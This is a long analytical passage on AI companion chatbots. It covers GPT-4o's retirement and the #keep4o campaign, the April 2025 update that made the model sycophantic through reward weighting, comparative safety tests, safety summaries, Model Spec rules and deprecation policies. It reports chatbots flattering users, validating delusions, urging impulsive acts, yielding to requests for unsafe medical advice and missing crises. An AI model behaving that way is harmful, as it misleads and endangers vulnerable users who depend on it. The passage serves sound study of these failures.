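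Poonsiriwong and colleagues would go further and design companions to end. Their mock-ups show a companion as a cloud so that users don't expect it to last. After a socially anxious user contacts a friend, the app suggests that this might be a good time to end the relationship with the companion, and later shows the user which friendships they have built. In one version the companion itself proposes the ending, which could feel like the rejection that Replika users described. The mock-ups are meant to prompt discussion and have not been tested as treatments. They suit new users better than someone who already considers herself married to a chatbot.

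Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes users mourning GPT-4o after its retirement. One of them, Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother, has been working with a human therapist to cut the time she spends with her ChatGPT companion from 15 hours a day to eight. She has also told her friends and family about the companion, so that they will know what she has lost if another update changes it.

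## Whether GPT-4o, the model users fought to keep, was less safe than its successors

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o, though Abbey and others who mourned it tend to describe it as a single companion. In the first year after its launch, the company released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI withdrew another update within days because it flattered people so much. Whether GPT-4o was less safe than its successors therefore depends partly on which version of it is compared with which successor.

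### The update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the flattering update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the reversal to 29 April. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

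The fault came from how OpenAI trained the model. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each reply combines several signals. In simplified form, with weights w and signals r:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

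Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A small change in the weights could therefore reverse which reply training favours.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

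Users' approval is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe, and that includes the later campaign to keep GPT-4o. But in April, restoring the older version made the chatbot both safer and more consistent with what users were used to.

The restored version may still have been too agreeable. In May 2025, after the rollback, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that he had made a mathematical discovery when he had not. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, so he was probably talking to the version that OpenAI considered more balanced.

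### Removal, return and retirement

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches it |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it as ChatGPT's default, and most users lose access |
| 12 August 2025 | It returns to the model menu for all paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lose it in their custom chatbots |

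Accounts of these events differ, mainly over what OpenAI restored and what it left available to developers.

The first removal gave most people, including those who confided in GPT-4o at home, no time to prepare. OpenAI withdrew the older models from its consumer apps when it released GPT-5 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Enterprise and education customers could keep using them for 60 days, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*.

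OpenAI then put GPT-4o back in the model menu by default for paying users, who could select it without changing a setting first, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. People on the free plan didn't get it back. GPT-4o didn't replace GPT-5 as the default model, though Keeman and Keeman write that OpenAI restored it "as the default for paying users", and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* uses similar words.

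The same confusion surrounds developers' access through the API, the interface that lets other software use OpenAI's models. Keeman and Keeman say the January 2026 announcement ended API access, but OpenAI (2026) announced no API changes that day. Months earlier, the company had told developers it would withdraw one version, chatgpt-4o-latest. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* gave the date as 16 February, and Wu records the removal on the 17th.

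That withdrawal mattered because chatgpt-4o-latest was the version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the most recent fixed version still available to developers dates from November 2024. A user who turns to the API for GPT-4o therefore gets an earlier model than the one they talked to in 2025.

In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised of GPT-4o that "if we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI ended up giving users 15 days' notice for GPT-4o. In May 2026 it gave them 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3, another older model.

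OpenAI's announcement said that newer models now had the warmth and customisation that people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't say that GPT-4o was unsafe. The 0.1% figure may understate GPT-4o's popularity, because free users couldn't choose it. If 300 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would still be 300,000 people.

### What the campaign asked for

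People who wanted to keep the model posted under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Both figures include the 6.3% of posts that did both.

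One user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For that person, a new model with the same chat history would not have preserved the relationship.

Lai also used software to search the posts for phrases about losing the choice of model and for demands based on users' rights. Such demands appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of the others. In the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Language of grief and betrayal didn't rise in the same way. Keeping the old model available might therefore reduce the anger about rights without easing the grief much. But 31 posts is a small sample, and people who write about being forced may already be inclined to write about rights.

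Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and 48% made a specific demand. The table shows the most common reasons as percentages of the posts that gave a reason, and the most common demands as percentages of the posts that made a demand. A post could contain more than one reason or demand, and those listed in the same row of the table are not linked.

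| Reason | Share | Demand | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% | Accountability from OpenAI | 46.3% |
| Style and quality of replies | 30.6% | Restoring or keeping access | 42.1% |
| Users' rights | 29.2% | An end to interventions in the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% | More control over which model they use | 19.8% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% | An end to stigma against users | 12.9% |
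| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% | Rights and welfare of people or AI | 12.2% |
| Other | 1.6% | A fair transition, including notice | 11.6% |

Users asked OpenAI to explain itself slightly more often than they asked for the model back. Only 1.1% of posts with a demand asked for compensation or another specific remedy. Relatively few asked for a fairer transition, though advance notice is easy for a company to give. Nearly half of those that did also complained that nothing equivalent had replaced GPT-4o, which longer notice wouldn't fix.

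The campaign's third demand conflicts with content limits. It covers objections to safety mechanisms, safety routing and other changes to how the model behaved. Many of these users wanted OpenAI to return the old model to the menu and also to stop altering its replies, sometimes including alterations made to protect people.

Both studies describe campaigners rather than ordinary users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged nearly ten posts each, so a few persistent people could strongly affect the percentages. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts. In a check of 200 posts, one person's labels for the main reasons agreed moderately to well with the majority label from five models, but Wu hasn't yet completed the same check for demands.

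A user in Lai's study wrote that GPT-4o "saved me from anxiety and depression". That could be true even if GPT-4o was dangerous to other users.

### What the lawsuits can add

Adam Raine died in April 2025, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. The lawsuits that his parents and Michael Lines filed against OpenAI, described earlier, give the plaintiffs' accounts rather than a court's findings.

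Even if every allegation about GPT-4o were true, counting lawsuits wouldn't show that it was more dangerous than its successors. A fair comparison would need a rate:

harm rate = people seriously harmed ÷ vulnerable users who talked to the model

Lawsuits reveal some of the deaths in which a model may have been involved, but not how many conversations it had. By Wu's count, GPT-4o was the default for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2025. If the company's later estimate of 0.15% also applied then, about 750,000 of them each week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With so many people using it for so long, GPT-4o could have been involved in more deaths than a later model even if it was safer in each conversation.

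Delays in filing lawsuits make it harder to compare GPT-4o's safety with that of its successors. A family may need months to find the chat logs and a lawyer, so a case about harm from a newer model may not have reached court yet.

A lawsuit can still provide evidence that a simulated test can't, such as months of conversation with a real person and, if the court orders it, a company's internal messages about what it knew before release. Such records could show that OpenAI ignored a particular danger in GPT-4o, whether or not other models shared it.

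### The same conversations with three models

Keeman and Keeman compared GPT-4o with two other OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, under the same conditions. They used 14 scripted conversations of ten user messages each, eight about mental health and six with a companion chatbot. In each script, the user discloses a problem, presses for advice, becomes more attached or distressed, and then moves towards a resolution. They ran every script five times with each model, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies.

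All three models had the same short system prompt, with instructions to be warm, helpful and honest about their limits. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking account of the conversation so far. The table gives the average for 70 conversations per model, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 (0.73) | 8.80 (0.81) | 8.83 (0.63) |
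| Reliability of information | 8.93 (1.00) | 8.77 (1.03) | 8.67 (0.73) |
| Consistency of persona | 9.70 (0.54) | 9.66 (0.55) | 9.66 (0.49) |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 (2.26) | 8.93 (1.64) | 9.20 (1.03) |
| Advice safety | 9.70 (1.05) | 9.39 (1.51) | 9.28 (1.56) |
| Boundaries between AI and user | 9.91 (0.38) | 9.83 (0.61) | 9.89 (0.47) |
| Weighted total | 9.07 (0.86) | 9.14 (0.83) | 9.20 (0.60) |

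GPT-4o was worse than GPT-5-mini at detecting crises and better at avoiding risky advice. Those differences were statistically significant, as was the difference in reliability, but the difference in the weighted total wasn't. GPT-4o therefore wasn't clearly less safe than GPT-5-mini by this study's overall measure.

Which model is safer depends on how much weight each quality gets. GPT-5-mini scored 0.79 points higher than GPT-4o on crisis detection and 0.42 points lower on advice safety. Leaving the other qualities aside, GPT-4o would be safer overall only if a point of advice safety mattered more than about 1.9 times as much as a point of crisis detection (0.79 ÷ 0.42). Keeman and Keeman give crisis detection the greater weight, and many people would agree when the user might die, but someone with panic attacks who wants to know whether to change their medication might disagree.

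### Why users may have felt a loss that the scores missed

Keeman and Keeman conclude that empathy didn't change. A rough calculation that treats the conversations as independent puts GPT-5-mini's empathy score between 0.13 points lower and 0.33 points higher than GPT-4o's. That range is fairly precise, but it doesn't prove there was no difference. In the mental-health scenarios alone, the difference was statistically significant, and GPT-4o scored lowest.

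Users may still have noticed a real change. Every model's median empathy score was 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for one to score higher. The rubric also measures whether a reply recognises and validates a feeling, which a chatbot could do in a tone that some users find cold. OpenAI accepted that the tone had changed, and on 15 August 2025 it made GPT-5 warmer because users found the original "too reserved and professional".

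Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so some were unusually moving, and people remembered those. This is a guess, because they studied no users. o4-mini also counts against it, since its empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's but there was no comparable campaign to keep it. They say this is because few people talked to o4-mini for company.

### Spotting a crisis early

Averaging the crisis detection scores obscures much larger differences. Only two of the 14 scenarios are labelled as crises, and a model could score 10 on an early message just because there was nothing to detect.

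In one of the two, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 on the second and third messages and failed to recognise the crisis in two of five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In the other, a user has suicidal thoughts. GPT-4o scored 6.0 on the first message, while GPT-5-mini scored 8.6. GPT-4o caught up only near the end, after the user had made the danger explicit.

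In a third scenario, which starts without any crisis, a lonely retiree chats to the system every day and gradually comes to depend on it. GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell from 10 at the first message to 4 at the eighth, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. GPT-4o was therefore more likely than GPT-5-mini to miss that he was in trouble, even though users like him might have grieved most for GPT-4o.

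GPT-5-mini did worse than GPT-4o when a user with panic attacks asked for advice, scoring 7.64 for advice safety compared with 9.68. In another scenario, where a manipulative user tried to extract unsafe medical advice, all three models gave way at the second message. GPT-4o averaged 7.58 over the whole conversation, GPT-5-mini 6.46 and o4-mini 5.84.

### More predictable about danger, less about advice

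Crisis-detection scores varied less for GPT-5-mini than for GPT-4o (standard deviation 1.03 versus 2.26), but advice-safety scores varied more (1.56 versus 1.05). Keeman and Keeman describe these as opposite risk profiles. They report the difference in spread as significant only for crisis detection, so the change in advice safety is less certain.

Each of these figures covers 14 different scenarios, so it reflects differences between scenarios as well as between runs of the same scenario. A chatbot that always scored 10 in seven scenarios and 5 in the other seven would have a standard deviation of 2.5, higher than GPT-4o's, even though its score in each scenario never changed. Some of GPT-4o's spread must come from scenarios it handled badly in every run.

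The conversation with the 17-year-old shows run-to-run variance better because the scripted teenager sent the same messages each time. GPT-4o's scores on the second and third messages had a standard deviation of 3.3, so the same disclosure could get a good response in one run and almost no recognition in the next. But two misses in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Estimating how often GPT-4o failed this teenager would take dozens of runs.

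If the result holds, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini would break version continuity but give the teenager more consistent behaviour in a crisis. The new model might sound unfamiliar, but it would be more likely to detect the self-harm whenever the teenager mentioned it. A demand for "consistency" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean keeping the familiar model or responding more reliably in a crisis.

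The change could also harm users who were used to GPT-4o's caution. The model reliably told people to ask a doctor about their medication, and Keeman and Keeman suggest that users may have experienced this as care. GPT-5-mini might give them a more direct answer, and they might act on it.

### What the comparison left out

None of the study's 14 scenarios involves a delusion or mania, and none of its six scores measures sycophancy. The study therefore didn't test for the fault that OpenAI found in the April 2025 update, or for the kind of agreement that drew Allan Brooks into his delusion. Sycophantic replies might even score higher on empathy, since the definition includes validating the user. GPT-4o could have been much more sycophantic than its successors without scoring lower.

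OpenAI has said that GPT-4o was less safe than its successors. According to Wu, the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, though it made this claim while launching GPT-5. SIM-VAIL, which simulated psychosis and mania, found that newer versions generally scored lower for risk.

The scoring has weaknesses too. The first author's company makes the scoring tool, and no clinician checked its scores. The tool and the scenarios may also share assumptions, since a clinical psychologist with 15 years' experience designed the tool and a psychologist with the same length of experience designed the scenarios. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which superficial features such as apologetic wording sharply changed language models' judgements of safety. If newer models mention a crisis more explicitly, the judge may score them too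 highly. The scripted users also couldn't react to the chatbot's replies. A real teenager whom GPT-4o misunderstood might have repeated the disclosure more plainly, or stopped talking.

The models tested weren't quite the ones in the dispute. Keeman and Keeman don't say which version of GPT-4o they used, so it may not have been the one campaigners used in 2025. They tested GPT-5-mini through the API, without ChatGPT's memory, system prompt or safety routing. They call GPT-5-mini the default for free users, but OpenAI's release notes list GPT-5 as the default for all logged-in users. OpenAI also updated GPT-5 in October 2025 to recognise distress better.

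OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o directly shaped the personalities of two later successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. As described earlier, both models also gave direct answers to RAND's high-risk suicide questions more often than GPT-5 did. No evidence shows that the warmer personality caused this, but a company that restores traits users miss should check whether it has also weakened a content limit.

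The evidence most strongly supports the narrow claim that GPT-4o was slower and less reliable than GPT-5-mini at recognising a crisis in these scripts. This serious fault would justify moving people in danger to a better model even if they objected. It doesn't explain why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from paying adults who used it to write fiction while leaving other versions available to developers. Someone who lost GPT-4o in ChatGPT could use it again in a companion app, protected only by whatever safeguards the app's developer had added.

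## How companies keep behaviour steady while changing their systems

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's tone, caution and ability to spot a crisis all changed together, but they don't have to. A company can keep the same safety standard when it changes the model, carry a record of danger from one chat into the next, or let users keep a familiar tone after an update. OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI have each tried some version of these measures, although most of the evidence on how well they work comes from the companies themselves.

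### The same standard for each new model

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. It had written detailed guides to good and bad replies in three kinds of conversation: those involving psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, those about suicide and self-harm, and those that suggest an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Outside experts reviewed the guides, which OpenAI used to train and score the model. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced replies that fall short of the guides by 65% to 80%.

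The guides and tests are meant to apply to future models as well as current ones. OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and the company said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies, such as mania, for future releases. Later models would go through the same kinds of test, though they might sound different.

The middle column of the results table gives the share of difficult test conversations in which an automated grader judged that the model met the standard.

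| Kind of conversation | Fewer poor replies in live use | Automated test, before and after | Fewer poor replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), "before" means the version of 15 August.

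The grader found a much bigger improvement than the clinicians did. By its scores, the failure rate on severe symptoms fell from 73% for the August version of GPT-5 to 8% for the newer version, a reduction of 89%. The clinicians found only 39% fewer poor replies from the newer version than from GPT-4o. If both results held for the same conversations, the August version would have failed more than five times as often as GPT-4o. But OpenAI said in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. The two methods probably used different conversations, or the grader was more lenient than the clinicians. Leniency would not be surprising, since OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to score it.

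Clinicians are also an imperfect check, since they agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures for live use don't include the original rate of poor replies, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

OpenAI also tested long conversations based on real situations and chosen because they were likely to make the model fail. It reported "over 95% reliability" but did not say how long the conversations were or define reliability. If the figure means that 95% of replies were safe, and failures are independent, a person who receives 20 replies has a 64% chance of at least one unsafe reply. OpenAI has reported 99% for newer models, which would reduce that chance to 18%, and 86% for an earlier model, which would raise it to 95%. These chances would be lower if unsafe replies tended to occur together.

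Testing every model against the same standard reduces the risk that an update removes a safeguard without anyone noticing, but it doesn't help if the standard is wrong.

### Safety summaries

OpenAI's safety summaries, which it described in May 2026, are meant to keep ChatGPT from answering a request when the risk is clear only from an earlier chat. For example, a man might tell ChatGPT on Tuesday that he wants to die, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask something that would be harmless coming from most people. Without the context from Tuesday, the model may answer him.

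A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes each summary, a short note about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT uses these notes only for serious safety concerns, and OpenAI distinguishes them from ordinary memory, which helps a chatbot personalise its replies. On Thursday, ChatGPT might use the note to withhold the dangerous part of the answer, try to calm the situation and guide the man towards help.

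In the notation used earlier, the policy is now written π(a|s,m), where m is the note. The man and someone without his history can send the same message and get different replies, even though the policy hasn't changed. A tester who sent only isolated messages would never see the difference.

OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but gives no period. Mental-health experts advised on when to create a note and how long the model should consider earlier events. The period matters for someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who wrote to ChatGPT for months. If a note lasted three weeks, a disclosure in the first month would no longer affect replies in the third. Keeping notes for years would also have a drawback, because the chatbot might still respond cautiously to an innocent question from a man who recovered long ago. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether users can read or correct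 a note.

OpenAI reports these gains from its own tests, which it designed to be difficult. It gives no baseline scores, but a safe-reply rate can't exceed 100%, so the size of each gain limits how high the old score could have been. The last column assumes the gains are relative, so a 50% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 60%.

| Test | Stated gain in safe replies | Highest possible old score |
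|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, within one long conversation | 50% | 67% |
| Harm to others, within one long conversation | 16% | 86% |
| Suicide and self-harm, across conversations | 39% | 72% |
| Harm to others, across conversations | 52% | 66% |

If OpenAI meant percentage points, the old score in the first row was at most 50%. Either way, the system gave an unsafe reply in at least a third of those cases before the update. Seven months earlier, the company had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations about self-harm. Both claims can be true, because the newer test focused on requests whose meaning depends on something the user wrote much earlier. But a high score on one set of long conversations is evidently a poor predictor of the score on another.

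The figures for separate conversations come from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI also tested other models to help ensure that the gains would last as it replaced older ones. This is a sensible way to combine stability with change, because a new model can use a note about what a user disclosed last week even if it writes in a different tone.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that many notes contain small slips, or that about one in six scores the minimum of 1 and the rest are perfect. A badly wrong note could do harm, for example by recording that a woman is suicidal when she was asking about her sister. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in user preference between replies written with and without the notes.

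Safety summaries reduce the risk that someone in danger has to start again with each new chat. They do much less about harm short of acute danger. A woman with OCD who is harmed by a chatbot's repeated reassurance, for example, may never reach that point, so the system may never write a summary for her.

### Written rules and written character

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, whichever model is current. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions to control what may vary. In the version OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October, the "root" rules rank highest, and nothing in a conversation can override them. System rules rank second, and OpenAI can vary them by product or by the user's age. Developers' instructions rank third and users' instructions fourth. Guidelines rank last, and the model can drop them when the context suggests it should. For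 example, a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing. Personalisation may not override anything ranked above a guideline.

That version added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". According to OpenAI's release notes, it discourages language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user thinks of the chatbot as a companion. The company also extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania.

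Under another rule, meant to prevent drift, the model shouldn't let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. If a chatbot has called a man's theory brilliant for two weeks and he then asks whether to phone a government agency, it shouldn't treat its earlier praise as authoritative. A model may still break the rule, because it bases each reply on the conversation so far.

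The Spec also mentions that some ChatGPT conversations grow too long for the model to process, so the system shortens them, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. A woman who disclosed suicidal thoughts in the first hour may assume that the chatbot still has that message in the tenth, when it may have been removed.

Anthropic gives more weight to character. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude’s Constitution*, dated 21 January, plays a crucial part in training. The document describes the values and behaviour that the company wants Claude to have. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's concern for Claude's "psychological security, sense of self, and wellbeing", partly because these "may bear on Claude’s integrity, judgment, and safety". On this view, a stable character is a safety measure. A desperate or deluded user might find it harder to change the behaviour of a model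 that is secure in its values.

Research on the Assistant Axis gives this idea some support, although the researchers didn't test Claude. Anthropic also keeps helpline banners as a separate safeguard for users at risk.

The two approaches also handle new situations differently. Anthropic explains its reasons at length because it thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values, which might lead Claude to do the right thing where no rule applies. A ranked rule is easier for an outsider to check, because a tester can write a conversation in which a lonely user asks the chatbot to replace his friends and see whether it agrees. Both companies have put their documents in the public domain, so anybody can build such a test. OpenAI has its own, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* as a way to measure how well models follow the Spec.

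A published document doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's replies may not always match its constitution, and OpenAI says something similar about its Model Spec.

### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI revised the Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, so the standard for its models' behaviour also changes. The latest version, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care.

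Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that the way a model responds should suit each user's language, culture and preferences. That leaves less written guidance to keep style consistent from one model to the next. Under the firmer rules that remain, the model should answer questions objectively and shouldn't adopt a point of view just to please the user, a kind of sycophancy that memory makes easier.

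A new section covers how the model should use what it has learned about a person. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should ask whether they want to make an exception, and place the order if they say yes.

That is reasonable for sweets, but it could be a poor rule for someone whose illness affects what they ask for. Suppose the woman with OCD tells the chatbot one calm morning not to reassure her about the cyclist. At midnight she asks for reassurance anyway, and when the chatbot checks whether she means it, she says yes. If ChatGPT treated her instruction like the one about sweets, it would reassure her. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this,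 at least by making an earlier instruction harder to undo. A company would have to do this carefully, since people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds.

Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI is moving closer to Anthropic. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the change as an echo of Anthropic's approach. Mowshowitz thinks the gap may have widened, because when OpenAI cut the style guidance it deleted passages about kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which he doesn't regard as matters of style. If he is right, OpenAI has removed part of the description of a steady character while trying to make room for different tones.

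### Letting users choose the tone

Much of what people miss after an update is tone, which is also what companies change most often. OpenAI's release notes describe at least five changes to the style of ChatGPT's Instant models between January and May 2026. The company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January, then "more measured and grounded in tone" 19 days later, on 10 February. It announced both changes in the notes on the day they took effect.

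OpenAI lets users choose a base style in the settings and adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use, so they are less likely to have to accept the company's latest default tone. But the setting is an instruction to whichever model is current, and the same instruction to be "warm" can produce different behaviour in two models. The setting also can't restore a companion's memories or the user's belief that the companion is the same individual.

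Letting users choose how warm a chatbot is creates its own risk, because the people who most want a warmer one may include those who already depend on it. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warns that emotional realism could make persuasive systems more dangerous. The ranking in the Model Spec is supposed to limit this risk, since a warmth setting can't override the rule on real-world ties. In principle, a lonely man can make his chatbot as friendly as he likes and it will still encourage him to call his sister. Testers could run the same conversations at each setting to measure whether it does so as often at the warmest one.

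Companies also change behaviour by accident. In January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 could think on one of its settings, and it restored the old level on 4 February. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to o4-mini within a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. But a model could become less warm towards distressed people without triggering more content flags. Detecting this would require tracking a measure such as the share of disclosures that get a follow-up question.

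### Retiring a model

Advance notice gives people time to save their chats, tell someone what is happening and try the replacement. OpenAI's notice periods in 2026 ranged from about two weeks to 90 days. Such notice reduces the shock but doesn't help people who dislike the replacement. A longer period may be painful for someone who spends it counting down the days.

When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically moves old chats to a newer one. After it retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, conversations that had used GPT-5.1 Instant continued on GPT-5.3 Instant. This preserves the content of the conversation, but a user who reopens a chat with a companion may find that it writes differently, with nothing in the chat to mark the change.

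Temporary access to an older model lets users keep the behaviour they know while they get used to the new one. OpenAI restricted access to o3 and GPT-4.5 to paying users, as it did with GPT-4o after its return. Free users may be just as attached to a model as subscribers, but they get no transition period. The larger risk is that the old model keeps its faults. If it is slow to spot a crisis, as GPT-4o seems to have been, extending access could leave some users with weaker protection for longer.

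Safety routing is a partial solution, because OpenAI can leave the old model in the menu for ordinary conversation and send sensitive messages to a safer one. But the router can still make mistakes.

According to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, Anthropic committed on 4 November 2025 to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a company that keeps them can run the model again. Anthropic will also interview each model it retires and write a report on it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this process, on 5 January 2026.

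These commitments reduce the risk that a model is permanently lost. They could also help settle arguments about safety. If a family alleges in 2028 that a retired model harmed their son, a court or a researcher could in principle request the same model and rerun the conversation a hundred times. But storing a model's weights doesn't help users who miss talking to it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that users who value a particular model must move to a new version, and that researchers lose access for comparative studies. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

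Cost is the main obstacle to keeping models available, because it rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Thezvi praises Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights as going further than anything he has seen from other AI companies, but he also wants practical ways for people to keep using old models.

### Character.AI's withdrawal from minors

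On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The deadline was 25 November, 27 days later.

Character.AI phased out open-ended chats for teenagers. According to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, it first limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. It also planned new features for making videos, stories and streams with the characters. A 15-year-old could therefore still see a familiar character after the chats ended but couldn't confide in it. Some might find this a gentler ending, while others might find it strange to make videos with a character they used to tell about their day.

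The ban reduces the risk that a minor will form a dependent relationship or receive a harmful reply, however worded, in an open-ended chat. No rule about single replies could reduce that risk as much. But the ban depends on knowing who is a minor. Character.AI planned to combine its own age-estimation model with outside tools, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about that process as well as praise from child-safety advocates. A teenager who passes as an adult keeps access to the chats, and an adult mistaken for a minor may lose it.

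The ban did nothing for vulnerable adults. It may also have hurt some of the teenagers it was meant to protect, if they talked about their feelings only with the character. To find out, researchers would have to follow teenagers who lost access and see whether they turned to a friend, another chatbot or nobody. The schedule was the same for teenagers who opened the app once a week and those who used it every night, although the nightly users would have needed much more help to stop.

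### Alerts to other people, and what outsiders found

OpenAI also has ways to alert people outside the conversation. A parent can link their account to their teenager's, and if automated systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent without sharing the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also announced plans to let adult users choose a trusted contact, who could be notified when the user may need support.

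Such a contact might have learned that Sophie Rottenberg was in danger, but only if she had named someone beforehand.

An outside test suggests that the alerts for parents are unreliable. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the product failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media, an American non-profit group, tested it. According to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, the alerts often came late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Late or missing alerts matter more than a small shortfall in a company's own scores, because a parent who expects a warning may take silence to mean that their child is fine.

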